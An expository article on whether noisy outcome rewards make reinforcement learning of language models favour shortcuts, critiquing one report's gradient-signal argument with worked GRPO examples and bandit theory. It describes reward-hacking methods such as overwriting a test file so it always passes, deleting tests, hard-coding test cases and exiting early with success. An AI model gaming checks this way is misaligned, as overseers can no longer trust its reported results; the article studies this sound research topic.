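# Does a noisy reward make reinforcement learning prefer shortcuts? The gradient-signal argument

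## How a model is trained on outcome rewards, and what a shortcut is

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a number called a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the initial training on text, mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Models trained this way sometimes learn to collect the reward without doing the task. According to the gradient-signal argument, this happens because the reward is noisy. To judge this argument, one needs to understand fairly exactly what a single training update does.

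Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *verifier* is the program, model or person that assigns the reward. The usual reward model is a neural network that scores outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on building an open model, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training that replaces this network with a checking function. The function returns yes or no, for instance according to whether an answer matches the known one.

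### Two tasks and their rewards

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition problem as one of its test cases: how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a pair works if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the total is 117.

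An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole output, based only on the final result. Here it is 1 if the final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise. A solution that gets all of the algebra right but counts (0, 0) twice ends at 118 and scores 0, while nonsense that ends in 117 scores 1. A *step-level reward*, which much of the literature calls a process reward, scores the individual steps. Clay and colleagues built one for this problem by having a language model judge the intermediate reasoning and give partial credit for any of five key parts of the correct solution. Under that scheme, the solution that ended at 118 could still get credit for its factorisation.

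The coding task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) and is based on an arithmetic game. The model receives two files and can edit both. `solution.py` contains a list of numbers, a target and an empty slot for an expression. `test.py` checks that the expression uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, the expression 3 × 5 + 7 passes. The outcome reward is 1 if the test file returns True without an error, and 0 if not.

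Real training runs are similar. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rules that compared its final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran its code against test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The rules did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks, including ones that score steps, because it had found that large-scale training exploits them. Outcome rewards are also convenient because, as Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, whether an answer is valid or a program passes its tests is often a property of the whole output, and good scores for single tokens are hard to get.

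### From a score to an update

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the outputs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The optimiser uses the gradient of this average, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Changing the parameters changes the probability of a given output but not its reward, so the gradient is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's reward times the gradient of its probability.

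Nobody can add up that sum, since the number of possible outputs is astronomically large. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and with this substitution the sum becomes an average over outputs that the policy itself would produce. A handful of samples then gives an estimate. For G outputs y₁ to y_G, sampled for one prompt x from a policy π, the estimated update is

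g = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of output yᵢ, and Aᵢ is the weight on that direction. The output becomes more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. In REINFORCE, the classic form of the method, the weight is the reward.

With an outcome reward, each output has one weight, and the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens. As Jang explains, the weight therefore applies equally to every token, including those in the factorisation, the filler and any slip along the way. An output also has to be sampled before the update can reinforce it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 training steps without progress, while a smaller model that started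 at about 0.5% never did.

Raw rewards make poor weights. Imagine a verifier that gave 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. Every sampled output would get a strong push upwards, and the update would depend mostly on which outputs happened to come up. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from each reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out why this is harmless. Probabilities sum to one, so no change of the parameters can raise all of them together, and the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own outputs is exactly zero. Subtracting a baseline adds a multiple of that zero. The expected update stays the same, provided the baseline does not depend on the output whose reward it adjusts, and with a sensible choice the estimate varies less from one sample to the next. (That variation is gradient variance, only one of several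 quantities that go by the name of variance in this debate.)

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the standard definition of the *advantage* as reward minus a baseline, and gives the expected reward for the prompt as the natural baseline. With this baseline, an output has a positive advantage if its reward is higher than the policy's average on that problem.

The expected reward for a prompt is unknown, though, so an older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which doesn't need the second network. The trainer samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward as the baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used sixteen outputs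 per question. The group average breaks the condition on baselines, since it includes the reward of the output it adjusts, but Han and Hu show that the effect is trivial. Compared with averaging over only the other outputs, it multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of eight this is 7/8, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. The full method also limits how much a single update can gain from large changes in the probabilities, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

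DeepSeekMath also describes a step-level version, in which each step has its own normalised reward and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end. If three steps have normalised rewards of +1, −1 and +1, the tokens in the first step get a weight of 1, those in the second 0 and those in the third 1. Different parts of one output can therefore get different weights, which is impossible with an outcome reward.

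### One group of eight

Suppose the policy attempts the pair-counting problem eight times and two attempts end in 117. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each rewarded attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. The other six each have an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero.

| Outputs with reward 1, out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage at reward 1 | Advantage at reward 0 |
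|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times a contrast. The contrast is the average direction of the rewarded outputs minus the average direction of the unrewarded ones. A lone success gets a large weight, but for a given contrast the group's update is largest when half its outputs are rewarded.

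Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested part of GRPO. Without the division, the contrast is multiplied by the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.11 for a group with one success and 0.25 for an even split. With it, the contrast is multiplied by the standard deviation itself, which is 0.33 and 0.5 for the same groups. The division therefore shifts weight towards very hard and very easy questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop it for this reason, but notes that questions with only a few correct answers, possibly the most instructive ones, would then count for less.

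When all eight rewards are equal, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update, whether the outputs all failed or all succeeded. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this advantage collapse. This happens often. A policy that solves a problem 25% of the time gets eight equal rewards in about one group in ten, and one that solves it 5% of the time gets them in about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would contribute no update.

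### Two ways to earn the same reward

A *valid solution* earns the reward by doing the task as intended, while a *shortcut* earns it some other way. In the Countdown task, the valid solution is to fill the slot with a correct expression. The model can also take a shortcut by overwriting `test.py` so that the check always returns True, or by changing the target in `solution.py` to a number it can easily reach. All three score 1. Khalifa and colleagues run a separate check against the original problem that isn't used in training, and count an output as a hack if it earned the reward but fails this check.

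*Reward hacking* is learning to earn reward through flaws in how the verifier assigns it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if some change from one policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

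Known hacks in larger software tasks include deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success status (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). A patch can also pass without tampering if it is wrong in a way that the tests miss. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solution attempts from the data used to fine-tune one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the task description mentions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call an incorrect solution that receives a positive reward a false positive, and a correct solution that goes unrewarded a false negative.

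A less obvious kind of shortcut occurs in mathematics, where a model can reach the correct answer by an unsound derivation. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be right. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases in the outputs of a small model trained on outcome rewards. They found 22 numerical coincidences like this one and 21 "miracle steps", where the correct expression appears after confused reasoning that doesn't derive it. Memorization probably explains many of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other kinds of flaw. The largest category, with 34 cases, was operations whose conditions the model never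 checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Some of these are closer to careless mistakes than to shortcuts, so any count of shortcuts in mathematics depends on how one defines them.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two larger models trained on outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models answered 117 of 146 problems correctly, but the reasoning was sound in only half of those solutions. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound derivation. These results show that outcome rewards leave plenty of room for unsound work. The study didn't compare the models with the same models before training, so we can't tell from it whether training raised or lowered the share of right answers with unsound reasoning.

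In the group of eight, one of the two rewarded outputs might have factored the equation while the other recalled 117 and wrote some algebra around it. Every token in both outputs would have an advantage of +1.73. Gui, as well as Mang and colleagues, point out that training on the outcome reinforces the shortcut just as it does the real solution. Yet training runs do not end in an even mixture of the two. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning on the Countdown task, with the same reward and the same loophole. Two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. If both kinds of output get reward 1, what could make training favour one of them?

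## The argument as stated and the measurements behind it

One answer is that the reward is too noisy for training to distinguish shortcuts from valid solutions. Kargi Chauhan (2025) makes this argument in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, a research report on the author's own website. The report covers three studies that compare outcome rewards, step-level rewards and mixtures of the two. In the first study, the outcome reward had 98 times the variance of the step-level reward, and Chauhan presents this gap as the mechanism behind reward hacking. Chauhan argues that when the reward varies that much, shortcuts and valid solutions are "indistinguishable by gradient signal alone" and the optimiser reliably finds the shortcuts, while dense, step-level feedback removes the ambiguity.

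The argument takes up only a few sentences of the report. It helps to separate its premises, because they need quite different kinds of evidence:

1. The outcome reward has high variance (a claim about measurement).
2. High variance makes shortcuts and valid solutions indistinguishable by gradient (a claim about learning dynamics).
3. An optimiser that cannot distinguish them finds shortcuts (also about learning dynamics).
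4. Step-level feedback lowers the variance (measurement).
5. So step-level feedback removes the ambiguity (a claim about the remedy).

Anyone with the logs of a training run could check premises 1 and 4 after choosing a definition of variance. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to check because they concern what an optimiser does over many updates. For premise 3, Chauhan also gives no reason why an optimiser that can't distinguish shortcuts from valid solutions should favour shortcuts, when one might expect it to end up with a mixture of both. Premise 5 follows from 2 and 4 only if variance is the only thing that prevents the optimiser from distinguishing them. A step-level reward could have very low variance and still give a shortcut the same score as a valid solution.

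### Other versions of the premises

Parts of this argument are common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) says dense rewards are "typically thought to reduce reward hacking", though the usual reason it gives is that they leave the model less room to hack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents step-level rewards as a way to reduce variance, which is premise 4.

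Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Walk the Talk*, try to prove premise 4 for one kind of training. Their model answers questions about images by zooming in and cropping. With each crop it also writes a short description of what it expects to see, and a second network scores how well the description matches the crop. These scores supplement an outcome reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. The proof starts from a standard identity for the variance of the gradient estimate g, where τ is one sampled output:

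Var(g) = E[Var(g | τ)] + Var(E[g | τ])

The first term is the variation that remains when the same output is scored again, and the second is the variation between outputs. Yang and colleagues assume that the score's variance for a fixed output is much lower for the step-level reward, and conclude that the whole gradient varies less. They don't derive this assumption, and it can't hold when the outcome reward comes from a program that compares an answer with the known one. Such a program gives the same output the same score every time, so the first term is already zero and a step-level reward can't lower it. They also don't compare the second term for the two rewards. Their last theorem links lower gradient variance to faster convergence, but doesn't distinguish convergence on a shortcut from convergence on a valid solution. The method itself did help, scoring 79.8% on a test with high-resolution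 images, against 77.8% for GRPO with outcome rewards. Its training also stayed stable at a stage where GRPO's collapsed.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues something close to premise 2, that outcome rewards are too coarse to separate flawed from valid reasoning when both reach the right answer. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is α + ε(1 − α). With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.64, of which 0.04 comes from flawed reasoning, and training reinforces that too. The flawed share can be much larger in practice. In 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, 26% of the correct answers contained flawed reasoning, as judged by the language model Claude.

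But Ye and colleagues call the resulting gradients biased, whereas Chauhan's premise 2 is about noise, because Chauhan infers the ambiguity from the size of the variance. Errors from noise point in a different direction each time and average out over enough samples, while bias remains however many samples one takes.

### The variance figures

For the first study, Chauhan used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion parameters. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Chauhan compared four rewards (outcome, step-level, a hybrid of the two, and an "adaptive" mixture that depends on difficulty) on problems of five difficulty levels, L1 to L5.

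The variance figures come from 50 training steps with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Reward variance was 0.1770 with the outcome reward and 0.0018 with the step-level reward. The standard deviations are about 0.42 and 0.04, roughly a tenfold difference. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, although a single seed is weak evidence for most purposes.

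What the numbers measure is much less clear, because Chauhan doesn't define the variance. It could be the spread of rewards within a group of outputs, the spread across a whole batch, or the movement of the average reward from one training step to the next. On some of these readings, 0.1770 may reflect little more than how often the model got the answer right. Chauhan also doesn't give the scale of the step-level scores. The chart's title equates lower reward variance with a smoother gradient, but Chauhan reports no measurement of the gradient. At most, the two numbers support premises 1 and 4. The claim that the gradient can't separate shortcuts from valid solutions is an inference from them.

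Chauhan later attributes the 98-fold gap to hard problems in particular and calls outcome rewards sufficient for easy ones. But the chart compares kinds of reward and doesn't break the variance down by difficulty. That breakdown would have been a useful test, because if noise causes hacking, hacking should start first at the difficulty levels with the noisiest rewards.

### When hacking starts

The report breaks down the onset of hacking by difficulty. The table gives the training step at which hacking began, or "never" if no hacking occurred within 10,000 steps.

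| Reward | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | never | never | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Step-level | never | never | never | never | 8,000 |
| Hybrid | never | never | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Adaptive | never | never | 5,000 | never | never |

With the outcome reward, hacking began on the three hardest levels, and it began earlier on harder problems. With the step-level reward, it appeared only on the hardest level, almost 7,000 steps later. The adaptive mixture shifts the reward for hard problems towards step-level scores before hacking would start. Its final hacking rate on L5 was 1.5%, compared with 50.6% for the outcome reward. Across all problems, it reached 67.9% accuracy with a hacking rate of 3.1%.

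These results fit the argument best, because hacking came later and less often under the reward with the lower variance. They can't establish that the variance was responsible, because a step-level reward also differs from an outcome reward in what it rewards. If the step-level part of the reward is what protects against shortcuts, the pure step-level reward should also do at least as well as any mixture. Yet on L5 the pure version eventually led to hacking and the adaptive mixture never did. With a single run, such a reversal could easily happen by chance, and Chauhan doesn't say how many runs are behind the table.

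Chauhan also doesn't define hacking or its onset. Chauhan mentions no separate check for hacks like the one in the Countdown experiment, and in mathematics the count depends heavily on the definition. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking, defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. Chauhan probably had a threshold in mind too, since the adaptive mixture is said to have "never" led to hacking on L5 but has a hacking rate of 1.5% there.

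The report's early-warning method supports the same conclusion. Chauhan describes hacking as a phase transition, an abrupt change like the collapse of an ecosystem. Systems close to such a change tend to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each fluctuation looks more like the one before. Chauhan therefore tracked the hacking rate at each difficulty level, removed its overall trend and calculated the correlation between successive values within a sliding window. A correlation above 0.7 triggered a warning. With the outcome reward on L4, the warning came about 700 steps before the onset at step 1,500. The hacking rate must already have been fluctuating when the warning came, so "onset" can't mean the first hack.

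The method gave no false alarms, and its average lead time ranged from 700 steps with the outcome reward to 2,800 with the adaptive mixture. Chauhan reports a recall of 0.33 for the outcome reward, where the method caught one of three onsets. It caught all five of the others. An abrupt onset would have little bearing on the five premises, because it could come from noise, from a shortcut with a higher average reward, or from something else.

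### Fifty steps and ten thousand

The earliest onset of hacking in the table is at step 1,100, but the run behind the variance figures stopped at step 50, so Chauhan measured the noise long before the behaviour it is meant to explain. Noise early in training could still lead to hacking later, but the report has no variance figures from around the time hacking began.

It is also unclear where the longer results come from. Chauhan says the variance figures come from "real" training but doesn't use that word for the onset table or the hacking rates. The latter two may come from longer runs of the same set-up, or from a simulation or extrapolation. Computing time alone wouldn't have ruled out real runs. The third study took about 96 hours of processor time on consumer graphics cards for 72,000 training steps. At that rate, four runs of 10,000 steps would have taken about 53 hours.

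Code or a full paper could settle the matter, but the report links to neither, and neither seems to be public. An undated publication list on Chauhan's website has entries on explainable AI, small spacecraft and engineering education but none on reward hacking, although the list may be older than the report. Until the definitions and logs are available, the onset table and the 34-fold difference are best read as claims that nobody else can check.

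### Results in the same report that point the other way

In the second study, Chauhan trained a small text classifier to judge the steps of mathematical solutions and then used it to supervise the same Qwen model on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Training used PPO and ran for 3,000 steps, with three seeds per condition. The model solved 14.0% of the programming problems before training, 43.0% after training on the classifier's step-level scores and 47.3% after training on outcome rewards. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 18.0%, 30.3% and 32.7%.

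Chauhan tests how well the classifier carried over from mathematics to code, and by that standard the result is good. It is less encouraging for the gradient-signal argument, because the outcome reward did better on both tests, including the one that matched the classifier's training. Training with an untrained classifier, whose scores were just as dense as the trained one's, made the model worse than no training, at 10.3% on programming and 12.3% on mathematics. The study measured accuracy and not hacking, so it doesn't show whether some of the gains with outcome rewards came from shortcuts.

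The third study has the most runs. Chauhan compared eight kinds of reward with three seeds each, for a total of 24 runs of 3,000 GRPO steps, and reports the final accuracy for five of the eight rewards.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 56.7% | 3.8 |
| Step-level | 21.7% | 2.1 |
| Hybrid, 0.50 | 37.0% | 26.2 |
| Hybrid, 0.75 | 58.0% | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 58.3% | 1.5 |

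Here the pure step-level reward finished 35 percentage points below the outcome reward, and the small spread between seeds makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Chauhan attributes the result to "verifier mismatch" without elaborating. Presumably the verifier's criteria for a good step didn't suit the problems or the model's way of solving them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that if the verifier rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. If mismatch is the right explanation, the step-level scores could have had very low variance and still have pushed the model in the wrong direction.

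The adaptive mixture beat the outcome reward by 1.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. The hybrids are hard to interpret because Chauhan doesn't say which of the two rewards the numbers 0.50 and 0.75 apply to. One run with the 0.50 hybrid fell from 81% to 0%. The other two must have ended at about 55%, so the low average comes from a single collapse.

The most direct problem for the argument is when accuracy began to fall. In the third study, the reward rose throughout training, but the model's true accuracy started to fall between steps 1,500 and 1,667. Chauhan calls this a Goodhart tipping point, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It came at about the same time with all eight kinds of reward. Chauhan concludes that the timing depends on training dynamics and the model's capacity, and isn't driven by the supervision signal.

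In the third study, the choice of reward moved the tipping point by at most 167 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the onset table, where replacing the outcome reward with step-level scores delayed hacking on the hardest problems by 6,900 steps. The tipping point and the onset of hacking may be different events, because accuracy can fall for reasons other than hacking, but Chauhan doesn't reconcile the two results. Final accuracy differs a great deal between rewards, so a defender of the argument could reply that noise determines how far true performance falls rather than when the fall begins. But the pure step-level reward had the lowest final accuracy.

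## The strongest case that noise favours shortcuts

Chauhan leaves open why noise should favour shortcuts over valid solutions. Research on learning from uncertain rewards suggests several possible reasons, which rest on different assumptions. Some depend more on the average reward than on the noise.

### Learners that avoid variable options

A learner that returns to what looks good will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell and March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001. For example, someone whose first meal at a restaurant is unusually good will go back and soon learn that the restaurant is ordinary, but someone whose first meal is bad may never go back to find out whether it was just bad luck.

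*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Suppose a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise it draws only one more. The expected average of all its draws is −0.14, although the true mean is 0. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so more variable options look worse, and it fades as the number of draws grows.

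A learner with this bias can end up preferring the safer of two equally good options. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove this for epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. Their theorem assumes that the random picks become ever rarer but never stop, that no option has a higher mean than one with a fixed payoff, and that the other options' payoffs are symmetric around their means. Then, even if other options have the same mean, the probability that the algorithm picks the fixed one approaches 1. The result also holds if the risky option pays +1 or −1 on a coin flip. While the risky option's observed average is above the fixed payoff, the algorithm keeps sampling it and the average keeps moving. Once the average drops below the fixed payoff, the algorithm rarely samples the risky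 option, so the low estimate barely changes.

Suppose a shortcut always earns 0.5 and a valid strategy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. A purely greedy learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far, choosing the valid strategy when they tie. It drops the valid strategy as soon as the zeros outnumber the ones, which eventually happens with probability one. This happens within ten tries of the valid strategy in 75% of runs, and within a hundred in 92%. The learner never returns to the valid strategy after that, because the shortcut's average stays at 0.5.

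Noise can make a greedy learner settle on the shortcut even when the valid strategy has the higher expected reward. If the valid strategy earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its mean is above the shortcut's, but the chance that the zeros ever outnumber the ones is 0.4/0.6, so the learner abandons it for good in two runs out of three. Epsilon-greedy eventually recovers because it keeps exploring, though in Haupt and Narayanan's simulations the bias against a better but riskier option lasted a long time. They also give two corrections that remove the preference for safe options. One gives more weight to rewards from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried.

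This example works only if the reward gives partial credit. If every reward is 0 or 1, a strategy's success rate determines both the mean and the variance of its reward, so two strategies with the same mean also have the same variance.

### Does this carry over to policy gradients?

The hot stove effect depends on a stored estimate that the learner stops updating. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO don't keep an average for each strategy. They use a batch of outputs to adjust the policy and then discard it. In the earlier example, the shortcut always earns 0.5 and the valid strategy earns 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip. With their common mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the shortcut's advantage is always 0. The valid strategy's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, so the expected update is zero. After some bad luck the policy will produce valid solutions less often, but the next one is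 as likely to be reinforced as discouraged. Noise therefore doesn't systematically favour the shortcut, although the policy can drift a long way in either direction by chance.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this. In a group of two with different rewards, the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1, whatever the size of the difference. Suppose the shortcut always earns 0.3, while the valid strategy earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The valid strategy has the higher mean, but in a group with one output of each kind it earns less than the shortcut 60% of the time. Its expected advantage is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training moves towards the shortcut. Without the division, its expected advantage would be +0.05. The division can also favour the valid strategy. If that strategy earned 1 with probability 0.6 and the shortcut always earned 0.7, training would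 move towards the valid strategy despite its lower mean. In larger groups the standard deviation depends less on any single output, so this distortion shrinks.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a related distortion in experiments. They trained models to predict the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome, with a reward that is highest on average for the true probability. In a small simulation, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value allowed, with an average error of 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for PPO and for GRPO without the division. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In this task one random outcome determines the rewards of the whole group, so the distortion doesn't depend on the group being small. *AlphaBet* (2026),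 which trains agents to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason.

These results are the best evidence here that noise can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there, though overconfident forecasts aren't shortcuts. The effect arises because the division makes the expected update differ from the gradient of the expected reward, so noise would not cause it under an unbiased method. It can reverse the order of two strategies only if rewards take more than two values. If both strategies earn only 0 or 1, the one that succeeds more often also wins more of the mixed pairs.

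### Committing too early

Policy gradients can also get stuck because of unlucky sampling. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this with bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options. In one bandit, a good option always gave a reward of 1 and a bad one always gave 0. The learner used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for options the policy rarely chooses. With the baseline set to −1, even the bad option had a positive advantage, so choosing it made the policy more likely to choose and reinforce it again. After 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs had converged on the bad option at three increasing step sizes.

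The rewards in this experiment had no noise, and the only randomness came from which option the policy sampled. The size of the variance doesn't explain the outcome either. In a second problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that gave the gradient the same variance. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7, while every run with the higher one reached the best option. They also prove that in some problems the lowest-variance baseline can lead to a worse option, while another baseline with more variance guarantees the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that a good baseline helps natural policy gradient by making the updates less aggressive, even though the variance can stay unbounded.

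The theory is more reassuring for ordinary policy gradient. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove that it converges to the best option when it learns from samples, whereas natural policy gradient and a version that rescales every gradient to the same length can each converge to any option. They assume noiseless rewards, which they call a significant limitation. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to noisy rewards and finds that policy gradient still converges to the best option at a constant learning rate.

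However, convergence in the limit may be little help to a training run of a few thousand steps. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the learner does well if its learning rate is small compared with the square of the gap between the best option and the next best. A gap of 0.01 therefore needs a learning rate roughly a hundred times smaller than a gap of 0.1 does. In a closely related continuous-time model, a learning rate only moderately above this scale leads to losses that grow in proportion to the length of the run. Noise can move the policy to the slightly worse of two good options, and the small difference in reward then takes a very long time to move it back.

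This is the most plausible way for noise to matter under a standard method. If a shortcut and a valid solution earn almost the same reward, a run with large updates could settle on either one just as easily. Noise would favour shortcuts only if the policy also produced them more often at the start or found them sooner. That may be true of guessing a familiar answer in mathematics, but it is less obvious for overwriting a test file. These proofs also give each option its own parameter, while in a language model an update for one output changes the probabilities of many others.

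### Tests that fail valid solutions

Software developers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes fails on correct code, for instance because a server responds too slowly. When the reward is 0 or 1, such noise is one-sided, because a valid solution should earn 1 and an error can only lower its reward.

Suppose flaky tests reject one valid solution in five, while a shortcut that overwrites the test file always passes. The average rewards are 0.8 and 1.0. In a group with four outputs of each kind, the expected mean reward is 0.9, so before any division a valid solution has an average advantage of −0.1 and a shortcut one of +0.1. Training will favour the shortcut, and no unlucky sampling is needed. (In the language of diagnostic testing, this verifier has a negative Youden's index.)

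The mechanism assumes that the shortcut avoids the flaw. A program with hard-coded answers to the test cases might still have to wait for the same slow server. If it also fails one time in five, its average reward is again equal to the valid program's. Overwriting the tests does avoid the flaw, which makes the flaw a systematic error for the policy, even though it looks random because the same valid program may pass on one run and fail on the next.

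The difference in average reward causes the hacking here, though someone who measured the rewards might blame the variance, which is 0.16 for valid solutions and zero for the shortcut. Reducing the noise without changing the averages would separate the two explanations. Larger groups do this, and they would only make the policy move more steadily towards the shortcut. Running the tests up to three times and accepting any pass would help because it raises the average reward for valid solutions, to 0.992 if the failures are independent. A shortcut that always passes would still earn slightly more.

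### Reward models that get the sign wrong

A learned reward model can give rewards that are too high or too low. These errors affect the update most when they give the advantage the wrong sign. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hacking often happens because reward model errors flip this sign.

They illustrate it with a bandit that has eight options, each described by six features. The true reward and the reward model agree on the first three features. For each unit of the other three, the reward model adds 0.4 while the true reward subtracts 0.1. Both rewards agree that three of the options are good and three are bad. The last two use only the features on which the rewards disagree. Their true advantages are negative, but the reward model gives them the highest advantages of all eight. Ordinary training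 converged on these two options, and the true reward collapsed.

Ono and colleagues calculated the exact expected update at every step of this experiment, so there was no sampling noise. The reward model was also fixed and would give the same option the same score every time. The policy therefore followed the average reward exactly.

The proposed remedy, SignCert-PO, calculates for each output how far the final layer of the reward model would have to change before the advantage changed sign. If a small change would be enough, the output gets less weight, and the most fragile outputs get a weight with the opposite sign. The tests on language models covered summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. A larger model, used in place of human judges, compared the outputs with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Ordinary training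 here means Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
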